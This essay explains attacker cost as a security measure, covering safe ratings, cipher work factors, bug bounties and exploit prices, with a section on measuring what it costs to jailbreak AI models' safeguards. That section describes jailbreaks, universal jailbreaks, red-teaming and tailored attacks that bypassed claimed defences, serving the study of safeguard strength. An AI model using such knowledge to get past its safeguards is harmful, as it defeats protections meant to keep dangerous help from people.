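# Attacker cost as a measure of security, and what it costs to jailbreak AI models

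## Measuring protection by what it costs to break

Attacker cost measures security by everything an attacker must spend to defeat a protection: money, computation, time, skill and the risk of getting caught. The measure exists because hardly any protection is absolute. A thief with a good drill and a couple of days can get into most safes, and a computer that tries every possible key will eventually decrypt a message locked with an ordinary cipher. A strong protection takes more to defeat than a weak one. Engineers have thought about safes and ciphers this way for decades. For software, Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, named the measure cost to break: the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system. Some AI researchers now want a similar figure for what it takes to get an AI model to give help that its developer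 meant it to refuse.

### Safes

Safe makers label their safes with the effort needed to break in. Blaze (2004) explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that every safe can eventually be opened, so buyers compare safes by how long opening them should take, what equipment it requires and how much evidence it leaves. In the United States, the best-known ratings come from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a testing organisation. The classes in ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011) include TL-15, for a door that resists tools for 15 minutes, and TRTL-60X6, for a safe that resists torches and tools for 60 minutes on all six sides.

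Those minutes are "net working time", which counts only the time a tool is on the safe. In the TL-15 test, according to American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, two skilled attackers try to open the door or cut a hole of six square inches, and the safe passes if they do neither within 15 minutes. Unlike most burglars, the testers have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart beforehand to see how it works, according to Safe and Vault Store, a dealer. So the rating is deliberately pessimistic. Blaze's extreme example is a US government container that is rated at zero minutes against forced entry but may still take an hour or longer to open in the field.

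How long it takes to break into a safe depends on the method. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024), the collected rules of US federal agencies, requires safes for certain controlled drugs to withstand 10 man-minutes of forced entry, 30 man-minutes of surreptitious entry (the kind that leaves no trace), 20 man-hours of lock manipulation and 20 man-hours of radiological techniques. The longest of these times is 120 times the shortest. A spy who wants nobody to notice the break-in needs longer than a burglar who doesn't mind leaving a wrecked door. Any single figure for attacker cost therefore assumes something about what the attacker wants and what he can tolerate.

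Blaze treats the ratings as guidelines for comparing safes, and they work well for that. He cautions that they don't guarantee a minimum break-in time, because someone may invent a better tool after the test. They also give little indication of the maximum, because no burglar works under laboratory conditions. The ratings also help an owner combine protections. If the safe holds for 15 minutes of hard work and the alarm brings a guard in ten, the two together protect much better than either alone. Blaze found nothing in computer security that was nearly as precise.

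### Ciphers

Cryptography comes closest to measuring protection by attacker cost, at least in theory. Its term for this cost is the work factor, meaning the effort needed to defeat a protection, and primarily the computation needed to break a cipher. The work factor is easy to calculate when an attacker can do no better than guess the key. A key of k bits is a string of k ones and zeros, so there are 2^k possible keys. The right one is equally likely to turn up anywhere in the search, so on average the attacker finds it about halfway through, after about 2^(k−1) trials, and each extra bit doubles that number.

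Turning trials into dollars takes two more numbers, the price of running the machine for a second and the number of keys it tests in that second:

expected cost = 2^(k−1) × (dollars per second ÷ trials per second)

The first factor depends only on the key, while the second depends on what hardware the attacker can get, and when. In *A Unifying Theory of Security Metrics with Applications*, Julisch (2009) likewise complains that the time required to break a password, a popular metric, can't be measured until someone specifies the software and hardware. A work factor in dollars also needs a date, because the hardware available to attackers and its price change over time.

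### Two locks that got cheaper to break

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which uses a 56-bit key, became the US federal cipher for unclassified data in 1977. Two decades later, US officials still maintained that multimillion-dollar networks of computers would need months to read a single DES message. To test that claim, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, built a DES-cracking machine in less than a year for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine won a public code-breaking contest, testing more than 88 billion keys a second for 56 hours before it found the right one. The previous record, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers, was 39 days.

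By the formula, an average search would take the machine 4.7 days, because it would have to test half of all DES keys (2^55, or about 36 million billion) at 88 billion a second. The machine was lucky to find the contest key after covering roughly a quarter of the possibilities. The price per key drops quickly after the first success. The first key cost EFF the whole budget, most of which went on one-time research and design, according to Rambus' *des key search*. If the machine then ran without a break for three years, it would find some 230 keys, at about $1,100 each before electricity and wages. A 128-bit key would take the same machine around 6 × 10^19 years.

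The $250,000 is a solid figure for one date, but the official figure it is compared with was a claim that nobody had measured. John Gilmore, who led the project, said that scientists had been arguing for twenty years that DES could be cracked quickly and inexpensively. Part of the apparent fall in cost in 1998 was therefore the government's claim losing credibility. Still, the cipher had not changed since 1977, while chips had become far faster. Gilmore expected better semiconductors to keep pushing the price down, in remarks printed by O'Reilly, the publisher of EFF's *Cracking DES*. The book records that the contest record fell again within six months, to 22 hours and 15 minutes, but this time nearly 100,000 PCs helped the EFF machine, so the improvement came from more hardware rather than cheaper hardware.

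The second case has a better-documented price, which fell for a different reason. SHA-1 is a hash function, a US standard from 1995 that reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit fingerprint. Digital signatures cover the fingerprint instead of the file, so if a forger can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint (a collision), a signature on the first is also valid for the second. Finding a collision by blind search takes about 2^80 computations. In 2005 a team of cryptographers published a method that needed only 2^69, which was still impractical.

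In 2012 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier estimated that a SHA-1 collision would cost about $700,000 in 2015 and $173,000 in 2018. By 2015 another team was projecting $75,000 to $120,000, using rented graphics processors. *The first collision for full SHA-1*, a 2017 paper by Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, cites both forecasts and presents an actual pair of colliding files. Finding them took about 6,500 years of ordinary processor time and 100 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

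The dollar price of that computation is less certain than the amount of computation. ZDNet's *SHA-1 collision attacks are now actually practical and a looming danger* gives $110,000 of rented cloud computing. A mailing-list thread preserved in *Google announces practical SHA-1 collision attack* (Steward, 2017) gives about $500,000 at normal cloud prices and $100,000 at the discount rate for spare capacity. One participant suspected that even this covered only the second phase of the attack.

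Three years later, *SHA-1 is a Shambles* (Leurent and Peyrin, 2020) estimated the price at $11,000, based on a stated rent of $35 a month for a consumer graphics card. Most of the drop seems to have come from better mathematics rather than cheaper hardware. On the same model of card, Leurent and Peyrin cut the work from 2^64.7 to 2^61.2 computations, a factor of about 11. At the same rent, the old method would have cost roughly $125,000, close to ZDNet's figure for 2017. Cheaper computing explains a large share of the fall only if the starting figure is the $500,000.

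They also carried out a more dangerous version of the attack, in which the forger chooses how both files begin. They estimated its cost at $45,000 but had paid $75,000, because rents, which move with cryptocurrency prices, were higher at the time and because they used some of the rented time for preparation. They noted that one such collision can be used against many victims, so the forger has to pay for it only once.

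SHA-1 shows the weakness of the formula. The figure of 2^80 was correct for an attacker who searches blindly, but it was only an upper bound on the cost of an attack. Nobody could compute the lower bound, because it depended on methods no one had found yet. Leurent and Peyrin write that "attacks only get better over time," which is about right for a defense that doesn't change.

### AI models: safeguards and jailbreaks

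An AI safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and ban the accounts of people who keep trying. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, users can change the model itself and switch off the outside filters. Engineers can't estimate a safeguard's work factor in advance, as they could from the thickness of a steel door or the length of a key, so someone has to measure it by attacking the safeguard.

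A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks are ready-made text that anyone can paste in, and others take a long automated search. Success is harder to establish than it is for a cipher such as DES, where a key either decrypts the message or doesn't. A model may give half an answer, or a confident wrong one, so every study of jailbreaks needs a judge to decide whether the attack worked. The judge is often another AI model, which also makes mistakes.

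A universal jailbreak is a reusable jailbreak that works on most requests in a harmful domain, such as questions about making a particular class of weapon. Each study sets its own threshold for "most", so two reports of a universal jailbreak may describe quite different things. The economics resemble those of the SHA-1 collision, because the discovery is expensive but only has to be made once, and each later use takes little more than typing. Without a universal jailbreak, an attacker has to find a new trick for every question.

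Red-teaming means authorised attempts to defeat a system's protections to find weaknesses. The UL testers with their blueprints are effectively a red team. When a red team breaks a model's safeguards, an attacker with the same skills and access could do it for about what the team spent. When the team gives up, the amount it spent is a lower bound on the cost of breaking them. Blaze's warning about safes applies here too, since the bound holds only for those testers and those techniques, and a better technique found next month could invalidate it.

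### Why a success rate is not a cost

Most published tests of jailbreaks report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack works, usually within a fixed number of attempts. This rate is easy to compute and compare, but it doesn't measure the attacker's effort. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two models asked for a defamatory article about a public figure. One complies at once, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the test allows ten attempts, both models score 100%, although the second took ten times the effort.

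Suppose each attempt to jailbreak a model succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, and the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Take a weak model with p = 0.9 and a stronger one with p = 0.4, and allow ten attempts. The success rates are almost exactly 100% and 99.4%, which most readers would consider equal. But the attacker needs an average of 1.1 attempts against the first model and 2.5 against the second. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals, but a generous limit on attempts still pushes every score towards 100% and hides differences that matter to an attacker who pays for each attempt.

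Attempts also differ in how much computation they take. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran three kinds of attack on a small open-weight model, with 200 harmful requests and up to ten attempts at each. All three succeeded on 99% of the requests. But by the time half the requests had succeeded, the average computation per request ranged from 8.2 trillion arithmetic operations for the most efficient attack to 20 trillion for the least efficient. A cryptographer would quote the lower figure, because an attacker has no reason to use more computation than that.

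A very low success rate can also mislead, and this error is more dangerous. The safeguard may be strong, or the testers may only have used weak attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others of 12 recent defences whose original reports claimed near-zero attack success rates. Attacks tailored to each defence's design got past them more than 90% of the time.

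## Cost to break and the rewards that bound it

Software companies had to worry about weak testers long before AI developers did. Schechter thought they could avoid the problem by offering a reward to anyone who could break their product, instead of picking the testers themselves. A company could then estimate the cost to break from the size of the reward that someone claims, or the size that nobody claims.

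Schechter was trying to solve a sales problem. Strong firewall sales suggested that customers would pay for protection, but they couldn't tell which of two complex systems was safer, and even experts had only rough rules of thumb. So companies competed on lists of security features. Rivals quickly copied the features, and everyone kept claiming to be the most secure. Schechter suspected that the time spent adding poorly tested features would have been better spent fixing flaws. Oracle, for example, promoted its products as "unbreakable", but new vulnerabilities were soon found in them.

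In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) compares the software market to a market for lemons, where sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. If buyers can't recognise secure software, a company can't charge more for it and has little reason to write it. Counting the holes a company has patched doesn't help buyers much, because the count depends partly on how many people use the product and makes a company that looks hard for holes seem worse than one that doesn't look.

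### What the definition includes

Nearly every word of Schechter's definition of cost to break affects the figure.

"Lowest" means only the cheapest way in counts. If a product has fifty holes that cost $50,000 each to find and one that costs $500, its cost to break is $500. "Expected" means failed searches count too. If a $1,000 search turns up a usable hole one time in ten, the expected cost is $10,000. "Anyone" means the cost is measured for whoever in the world could do it most cheaply, who may know the product well or live somewhere with low wages. "Discover and exploit" covers both finding the hole and writing working code that uses it. Someone who already knows of a hole has no discovery cost, so the measure is useful only once the company has repaired every known hole.

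The definition doesn't account for how much damage a security hole can cause. A hole that lets a stranger take over the machine counts the same as one that exposes something trivial. According to Ozment, Schechter dealt with this in later work by paying the full reward for an important security hole and a fraction of it for a lesser defect.

### Earlier ways of pricing holes

The company RSA had already tried something similar for its cipher, which depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its two prime factors. It published a list of such numbers and offered prizes of up to $200,000 for factoring them. Schechter thought the reward had put a reassuring lower bound on the cost of breaking the cipher and might have helped the industry adopt it. RSA paid prizes of up to $20,000 for smaller numbers, but nobody had claimed the $200,000 prize when the company closed the challenge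 in 2007. Prizes suit ciphers well because anyone can check a claim by multiplying two numbers. Still, a person with a cheap way to factor numbers that size could probably have earned far more than $200,000 by keeping it secret.

In 2000, two Harvard researchers proposed a more ambitious plan, a market in vulnerability credits. Camp and Wolfram (2004), in *Pricing Security*, treat insecurity as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, as pollution does. Schechter understood the credits as a new currency that the government would issue, and he doubted that anyone could define the unit. Camp and Wolfram had suggested measuring a vulnerability's consequences by the processing power of the affected machine, but the machine's network connection or the information on it may matter more. He also thought voters would never accept fines for people who failed to secure their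 home computers. His own scheme also used a market, but without government involvement.

### When someone claims the reward

Suppose a company pays $5,000 to the first tester who supplies a working exploit against a rival's product. An exploit is code or a method that turns a vulnerability into a break-in. Schechter reasons that a criminal could have bought the exploit from the same tester for the same price. The product's cost to break is therefore at most $5,000, and probably less, since the tester presumably made a profit. Much of the test's appeal is that the company doesn't need the rival's permission to run it.

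It is doubtful that a criminal could buy an exploit for the same price as a software company, because many people who would sell to the company would refuse to sell to a criminal or would charge far more for the risk. But the argument doesn't need a criminal buyer. The definition covers anyone, including the tester, so it is enough that the tester expected to spend no more than $5,000 on the search.

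Even this version can fail because of luck. If 100 hobbyists each put in $500 worth of time and one of them finds a hole, the winner has spent $500 and collects $5,000, but the search cost $50,000 in total. A thief who had to fund every attempt would have spent ten times the reward. Some people also search at a loss. Ozment describes analysts who look for holes for enjoyment or reputation and report them for free. A single claim is therefore fairly weak evidence of the expected cost, and ten claims in quick succession for the same reward would be much stronger evidence.

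The upper bound also no longer holds once the rival repairs the hole. Schechter therefore wanted a trusted third party to verify the exploit and its price on customers' behalf without revealing the details to the rival, and the seller to sign a confidentiality agreement. This would protect the company's advertising claim but leave the rival's customers with an unrepaired hole that at least one outsider knows how to exploit.

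### When nobody claims it

A company that wants to show that its product has a high cost to break can offer a reward for every new hole, repair each one, and wait until the reports stop. Suppose they stop when the reward is $10,000. The company concludes that the cost to break is at least $10,000, because anyone who could find and exploit a hole for less would have profited by reporting it.

This conclusion depends on five assumptions: anyone may enter, the people able to find holes hear of the offer, reporting is safe and anonymous, nobody else pays more, and the company repairs every hole it learns about. If all five hold, a programmer who can find and exploit a hole for $2,000 will report it, collect the $10,000 reward, and make $8,000. If one fails, she may stay silent, and the company will then advertise a cost to break of $10,000, five times the real one.

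Someone who could break in for less than a $10,000 reward may not be eligible to claim it. If the company accepts reports only from 20 consultants, and the cheapest of them would need $15,000 worth of working time, the reward stays unclaimed. This shows only that a break-in would cost those consultants more than $10,000.

Someone who could find a hole may never hear about the reward. Suppose five people in the world could find one for less than $10,000, and each has a one-in-ten chance of hearing about the offer. The chance that none of them hears is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the reward would probably go unclaimed for lack of publicity alone.

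A tester who reports a break may risk a lawsuit. If she sees a 5% chance of a suit that would cost her $200,000, her expected loss is $10,000, which cancels the whole $10,000 reward. At a 1% chance, her expected loss is $2,000, so an unclaimed $10,000 reward supports a lower bound of only $8,000 on the cost to break. *Strengthening DoD Cyber Security with the Vulnerability Market* (Panton, 2013), a US Air Force graduate project, therefore recommends that the Department of Defense promise testers anonymity and freedom from prosecution as well as cash.

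An exploit broker, a firm that buys exploits and resells them, usually to governments, may offer her more than the company does. If it offers $50,000, she will probably sell to it, and the company will hear nothing. Schechter argued that exploits sold for less than the reward should still reach the company, because a criminal who pays $6,000 for one can report it anonymously for the $10,000 reward. That doesn't work for offers above the reward. Ozment accepts that the company will never learn of holes that fetch more on the black market, or that the finder would rather use himself.

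Finally, the company may be slow to repair the hole. Suppose it pays her and then takes 90 days to release a patch. Another programmer can find the same hole for $2,000 in that time, but he gains nothing by reporting it because only the first report earns money. The company receives no more claims, even though the cost to break is still $2,000.

For rewards to raise the cost to break, repairing holes must also make the next one harder to find, and researchers disagree about whether it does. If a product has a thousand holes that cost $2,000 each to find, a company offering $10,000 per hole will pay out $10 million before the reports stop. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea*, looked for signs that software improves as people find and patch its holes. He could not rule out that the rate of discovery stays constant over long periods. Schechter and Ozment assumed instead that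 some holes are easier to find than others and that testers find those first. A later analysis, described in Lemos's *Bug Bounties Fail to Find Many Software Flaws, Researchers Say* (2015), suggests that rewards work best for clearing out the easy holes. If so, they can raise the cost to break from a low starting point, but raising it further may be much harder.

The inference also assumes that people who find vulnerabilities respond to price, but money isn't every hacker's main motive, as Help Net Security's *How can defenders gain advantage in the 0day market* points out. More than twenty years after Schechter's proposal, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) still reports that little is known about how rewards affect results.

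People can easily read too much into an unclaimed prize, as Panton does. At a security conference in 2013, Google offered $110,000 for each successful break-in to its Chrome operating system through a web page, and nobody collected. Panton concludes that this "effectively placed" the system's cost to break at $110,000, but the prize was at best a weak lower bound, because the offer ended with the conference. Panton's own price list also shows exploits for the Chrome browser selling for up to $200,000, so the people most skilled at finding exploits may have had a better offer.

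### A reward that rises until someone takes it

A fixed reward can be wasteful. If the company offers $10,000 and the programmer would have reported her hole for $2,001, the company has overpaid by almost $8,000, and it will overpay again for every hole that someone would have reported for less. Schechter suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. Camp's *The State of Economics of Information Security* describes the same mechanism with an opening offer of perhaps $10,000, to which the reward returns each time someone finds a hole.

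Suppose the reward starts at $100 and rises by $100 a day. The programmer breaks even on day 19, when it reaches $2,000. She would like to wait for more, but another tester can find the same hole for $3,000 and could profitably report it after day 29. She therefore reports it between those two days, and the company pays $2,000 to $3,000 instead of $10,000. Competition among the testers gives the company a reasonable estimate of the cost without knowing anyone's expenses. A companion paper, *How to Buy Better Testing Using Competition to Get the Most Security* (Schechter, 2002), uses the resulting market price as the measure of quality. The disadvantage is that a hole someone could have reported on the first day may stay open for weeks.

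The reward at any moment is

R = R0 + r × t

where R0 is the starting amount, r the daily increase and t the number of days since the last claim. The formula makes the budget fairly predictable. Each claim costs R0 plus the increases since the previous claim, and the waiting times between claims can't add up to more than the length of the programme. If testers report v holes over T days, the company pays at most v × R0 + r × T. For 20 holes in a year, with a $100 start and an increase of $1 a day, that comes to $2,365. The company has to guess v, of course, and a bad guess can ruin the budget.

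Ozment gives the example of an invented company that tests a product before release by offering a reward for finding a security hole. The reward starts at $100, and the company begins selling the product after two weeks, when the reward has reached $436 and nobody has claimed it. (Ozment says that the reward rises by $1 a day, but he calculates with $1 an hour.) After release the reward starts at $250, which the company advertises as its security assurance. When a competitor boasts that nobody has found a hole in its product, the company buys one for $100. It can now advertise that its own product costs at least $250 to break and the competitor's at most $100. The competitor has to respond with a reward of its own.

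### The market as an auction

Ozment argued that Schechter's market was better understood as an auction, specifically a reverse Dutch auction. In an ordinary Dutch auction, the price starts too high and falls until a buyer accepts it. Schechter's market has one buyer and an unknown number of sellers, so the price starts too low and rises until a seller accepts it. Ozment preferred this format to sealed bids or rounds of competing offers because testers can claim the reward at any time. Other formats would make them wait for the next round or a counteroffer, and a tester might sell the vulnerability to criminals in the meantime.

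Auction theory also shows why the winning price can be well above the lowest cost of finding the hole. The standard models assume that all bidders draw their valuations from the same distribution, but testers live in countries with very different wages. A tester with low costs may therefore hold out for a high reward and lose to someone with higher costs who reports earlier. The price also depends on how many testers take part. They have to learn the product before they can find anything, and most of that effort earns nothing. Ozment recommends a high starting reward to attract them, and a commitment to keep the auction going for a minimum period or until a minimum sum has been paid.

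Some of Ozment's objections concern cheating. A tester can report a hole, collect the reward, and then sell the exploit to criminals, who use it until the patch comes out. The programme has then made the product temporarily less secure. Ozment suggests withholding part of the reward if attacks appear before the patch. But if the company withholds $5,000 of a $10,000 reward, a tester who resells the exploit for $8,000 makes $13,000 instead of $10,000. The company can't withhold the full reward, because it also wants reports of holes that criminals are already using. Ozment doesn't think the problem has a complete solution.

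An engineer at the company could also plant a hole for a friend to report, and the two could split the reward. Testers could agree to stay quiet until the reward has grown, although this is risky if they don't know how many others are looking. The company itself might cheat by having an accomplice report a planted hole when the reward gets uncomfortably high. Ozment expects fear of damaging its reputation to restrain a well-regarded company.

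Other problems would remain even if everyone were honest. A company that advertises $20,000 must be ready to pay that for every new hole, so 50 reports would cost it $1 million. That many reports are plausible just after release, when customers start using the product in ways the testers never tried. Buyers may then see all the patches and decide that the product is insecure, which would defeat the purpose of the auction. The company would also pay for reports that it used to get for free, and it may have to give free copies of its software to people who have no plans to test it. Ozment still considers the auction clearly useful before release but is less sure about using it afterwards, when customers would rely on the advertised figure.

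### How much is enough

Even a reliable lower bound of $10,000 on the cost of breaking a system is little help to a buyer who doesn't know what an attacker stands to gain. In an example from Schechter's paper, a system that costs at least $1,000 to break seems strong enough to protect $100 from an attacker who wants money, since he would lose at least $900.

A footnote adds that this assumes the attacker can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Suppose the same software protects $100 at each of many companies. The thief still pays $1,000 to find and exploit the hole, but he can then use it against all of them. He breaks even after ten thefts. The eleventh puts him $100 ahead and brings his cost per theft below $100.

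Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief*, turned the footnote into a model. Their serial thief attacks one victim at a time until someone discovers how he gets in. Each successful theft brings loot L, but an attack fails with probability Pf. With probability Pc the authorities catch and convict him, at a cost to him of F. With probability Pd the attack exposes the exploit and the software company patches the hole. A single attack is therefore worth (1 − Pf) × L − Pc × F on average, and the thief can attack again with probability 1 − Pd. Adding up all the attacks he can expect to make gives

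value of the exploit = ((1 − Pf) × L − Pc × F) ÷ Pd

With $100 of loot, no failed attacks, no convictions and a 10% chance of exposure each time, the exploit lasts for ten thefts on average and is worth $1,000. This is the point at which a $1,000 break-in cost stops protecting the $100. If the chance of exposure is 1%, the exploit is worth $10,000. This value is also what a thief would pay for the exploit, so a company can use it to check whether its reward is likely to outbid him.

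The formula shows several ways to make theft less profitable. Doubling the chance of exposure halves the exploit's value, even if nobody catches the thief. Stopping half the attacks cuts the value by at least half, and by more if the thief risks punishment. For example, if each attack also carries a 2% chance of a conviction that costs him $1,000, the exploit is worth $800 when every attack succeeds and $300 when half of them fail. Schechter and Smith also conclude that companies protect one another by sharing what they learn from attacks, because a thief who robs a company that shares information is more likely to lose his exploit.

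Patching does little against a thief who automates the attack and hits many victims before a patch is ready. In the model, this parallel thief is limited because each additional victim increases his risk of losing everything. If each victim holds $100 and adds one percentage point to that risk, his best choice is to attack 50 victims, for a 50% chance of $5,000, worth $2,500 on average. If each adds only a tenth of a percentage point, he attacks 500 and can expect $25,000. Schechter and Smith think the added risk will be very small where all the victims rely on the same packaged defences, so they recommend more varied ones.

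Reuse is a serious problem for the advertised reward. Ozment says that a product can safely protect information only if its total worth, across all customers and installations, is no more than the unclaimed reward. He concedes that the total for a widely used product will almost certainly be higher. He responds that stolen information is hard to turn into money and that the reward is mainly useful for comparing products. The second argument is stronger. If one product costs at least $250 to break and another costs at most $100, the first is harder to break, even if neither amount would deter a thief.

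*Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) uses "security strength" for the expected cost of finding a hole, and "security risk" for something that also depends on the attackers, including how many there are. The same product can therefore be safe enough for one customer and not for another. The simple comparison of $1,000 with $100 works reasonably well against a dishonest employee, who typically robs one employer once. It fails against terrorists because they benefit from the damage itself, not because of reuse. Schechter and Smith's calculation of loot therefore can't show how high the cost must be to stop them.

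## What bug bounties and exploit prices reveal

Schechter wanted to use rewards to measure security. Most companies that run a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, want to fix the flaws before someone exploits them, and exploit brokers want something they can resell. But their offers are often the only public dollar figures on how hard a product is to break, so people treat them as measurements anyway. For example, a $2 million reward for breaking into an iPhone can seem to prove that the iPhone is very secure.

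### Four different numbers

People who discuss exploit prices often mix up four amounts of money. The cost of an exploit is what its developer spends on wages, equipment and computing, including on searches that lead nowhere. The vendor, the company that makes the software, may pay a bounty for a report. A broker may pay for the same exploit on condition that it stays secret. The final buyer, usually a government agency or a spyware company, pays the broker's price. Only the cost measures the product's security directly, and exploit developers rarely publish it.

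Vendors buy exploits to repair the flaws behind them, while brokers sell exploits to customers who need those flaws to stay unrepaired. The most valuable exploits use a zero-day, a vulnerability that the vendor doesn't know about and therefore hasn't repaired. Once the vendor learns of it and releases a patch, a spy can no longer rely on it. In 2016 the broker Exodus Intelligence generally outbid vendors, and Fortune (2016) reported that it also offered researchers a possible quarterly bonus for keeping quiet. A broker's price therefore includes a payment for silence, which has nothing to do with how hard the flaw was to find.

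Even a broker's published price is only an offer. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, puts actual payments at 30 to 70% of the advertised maximum, so a $2 million offer would mean $600,000 to $1.4 million. That range is a rule of thumb, but one broker's budget also suggests that it seldom pays the maximum. In 2024, Crowdfense advertised up to $9 million for a single submission out of a total of $30 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*, so three purchases at the top price would have used up nearly all of the budget.

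The final buyer's price is the hardest to learn. One of the few confirmed sales in the compilation dates from 2007, when the security researcher Charlie Miller sold a Linux exploit directly to a US government agency, without a broker, for $50,000. The best evidence on sales through middlemen comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a US research institute. In passages reproduced by blkstone (2017), in *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*, a firm that develops exploits told them it charged three to five times the prices on the broker Zerodium's public list. At that rate, an exploit listed at $500,000 would have cost the firm's customers $1.5 million to $2.5 million. The firm was describing its own prices, but if its account is even roughly right, the public lists are a poor guide to what governments pay.

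### What an iPhone exploit has fetched on paper

Brokers mostly kept their price lists private until Zerodium, which opened in July 2015, began advertising its prices. That September it offered $1 million for an exploit against iOS 9, then the iPhone's operating system, and a year later it offered $1.5 million (Kerner, 2017). In 2017 it had separate prices for zero-click attacks, which need no action by the phone's owner, and for attacks that need the owner to do something, such as tap a link. Security Affairs' *Zerodium payouts for Messaging, Email App Exploits are $500,000* lists both prices, and SecurityWeek reports the higher ones that followed in 2019.

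Crowdfense, which is based in the United Arab Emirates, pays for a "full chain", a series of exploits that together give an attacker control of the device. Its first programme offered up to $3 million, according to Apple World Today, and Cyber Defense Magazine's *Vulnerability research hub Crowdfense is willing to pay $3 Million* (2019) gives the same figure a year later. In 2023 the Russian broker Operation Zero offered $20 million. In August 2026 the blogger lucavauda, in *Failure got cheap*, still quoted Crowdfense at up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit.

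For years, Apple offered smaller rewards than the brokers did. In October 2025, it announced that it would double its top reward to $2 million starting in November (Apple, 2025). Bonuses for finding flaws in test versions of its software and for bypassing the iPhone's optional Lockdown Mode can bring the total above $5 million.

Every amount in this table is the maximum on offer. None is a payment.

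| Date | Who made the offer | What it was for | Maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Zerodium | iOS 9 exploit | $1 million | Kerner |
| By August 2016 | Zerodium | iOS exploit | $500,000 | Fortune |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iOS exploit | $1.5 million | Kerner |
| August 2017 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | $1.5 million | Security Affairs |
| August 2017 | Zerodium | iPhone, with user interaction | $1 million | Security Affairs |
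| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | $2 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, one click | $1.5 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iOS or Android, full chain | $3 million | Cyber Defense Magazine |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | iOS or Android | $20 million | SecurityWeek |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click | $5–7 million | Security Affairs |
| Until November 2025 | Apple | iPhone, zero-click chain | $1 million | Apple |
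| Until November 2025 | Apple | iPhone, one-click chain | $250,000 | Apple |
| From November 2025 | Apple | iPhone, zero-click chain | $2 million | Apple |
| From November 2025 | Apple | iPhone, one-click chain | $1 million | Apple |
| August 2026 | Crowdfense | iOS, full chain | $7 million | lucavauda |

Individual buyers have raised their offers for iPhone exploits by much less than the twentyfold difference between one broker's $1 million offer in 2015 and another's $20 million offer in 2023. Zerodium's zero-click offer rose by a third between 2017 and 2019, Crowdfense's top iPhone offer more than doubled in the five years to 2024, and Apple's doubled in 2025. The 2015 and 2023 offers came from brokers with different customers and conditions, so comparing them doesn't show that exploits became twenty times as expensive.

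The lists can also be out of date. SecurityWeek reported that Sergey Zelenyuk, Operation Zero's chief executive, said Zerodium and Crowdfense were probably paying more than their public lists showed and hadn't updated them. He had an interest in making his own company's $20 million offer look normal, but he was also well placed to know. Published prices may therefore be too low if the list is old, though they may also be too high because brokers rarely pay the maximum.

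Apple is more open than the brokers about what it has paid. Between 2020 and October 2025 it paid over $35 million to more than 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each. It paid $500,000 each for several reports. Apple's announcement doesn't mention any payment of the full $1 million then on offer for a zero-click chain.

### Do rising prices prove rising security?

Security Affairs noted that Crowdfense attributed its 2024 price increase to better vendor security. TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise* reports that Google made a similar argument in 2024, saying that as its products become safer, bugs get harder to find and so deserve larger rewards. Apple says that its newer defences have made working exploits much harder and more time-consuming to develop, and that it raised its rewards to keep researchers interested despite the difficulty.

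Exploit prices partly reflect development costs. Nobody develops exploits at a loss for long, so if the cost rises above the price, sellers will drop out until buyers offer more. But the cost sets only the minimum price. The maximum is what the exploit is worth to the buyer, and the price can fall anywhere between the two. For example, an exploit might cost $300,000 to develop and be worth $1 million to an intelligence agency. If the agency's main target buys an iPhone and the exploit becomes worth $3 million, the price could triple without any change to the phone's security.

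Zerodium's early offers show how loosely exploit prices can track difficulty. By August 2016 it had halved its million-dollar offer for an iPhone exploit, and in September it offered $1.5 million. Apple released a new version of iOS that month, which may explain part of the increase, but the difficulty of breaking into an iPhone is unlikely to have halved and then tripled within a year.

Many of the increases are more likely due to demand. In 2017 Zerodium offered up to $500,000 for exploits against messaging apps such as WhatsApp and iMessage, and in 2019 it doubled the maximum to $1 million. Security Affairs linked the 2017 prices to police and intelligence services, whose investigations had been hampered by encrypted messages. Encryption makes messages harder to intercept in transit. An agency that can't intercept them has to break into the phone instead, so it will pay more for an exploit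 even if the phone and the app have become no harder to break into.

Buyers also pay for exclusivity and reliability. Crowdfense pays its top prices for exclusive, unreported exploits, since every additional user raises the chance that the vendor will notice an attack and fix the vulnerability. Miller's buyer first wanted his exploit to work on a particular version of Linux, and paid the $50,000 after they renegotiated without that condition. Apple reserves its highest rewards for complete exploit chains that work on its latest hardware and software.

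Legal risk can raise a price too. Someone in the United States or Europe who sells to a Russian broker probably takes a much greater legal risk than someone who reports the same flaw to Apple. Part of Operation Zero's $20 million may compensate sellers for that risk, and that part would reflect the buyer's position more than the phone's defences.

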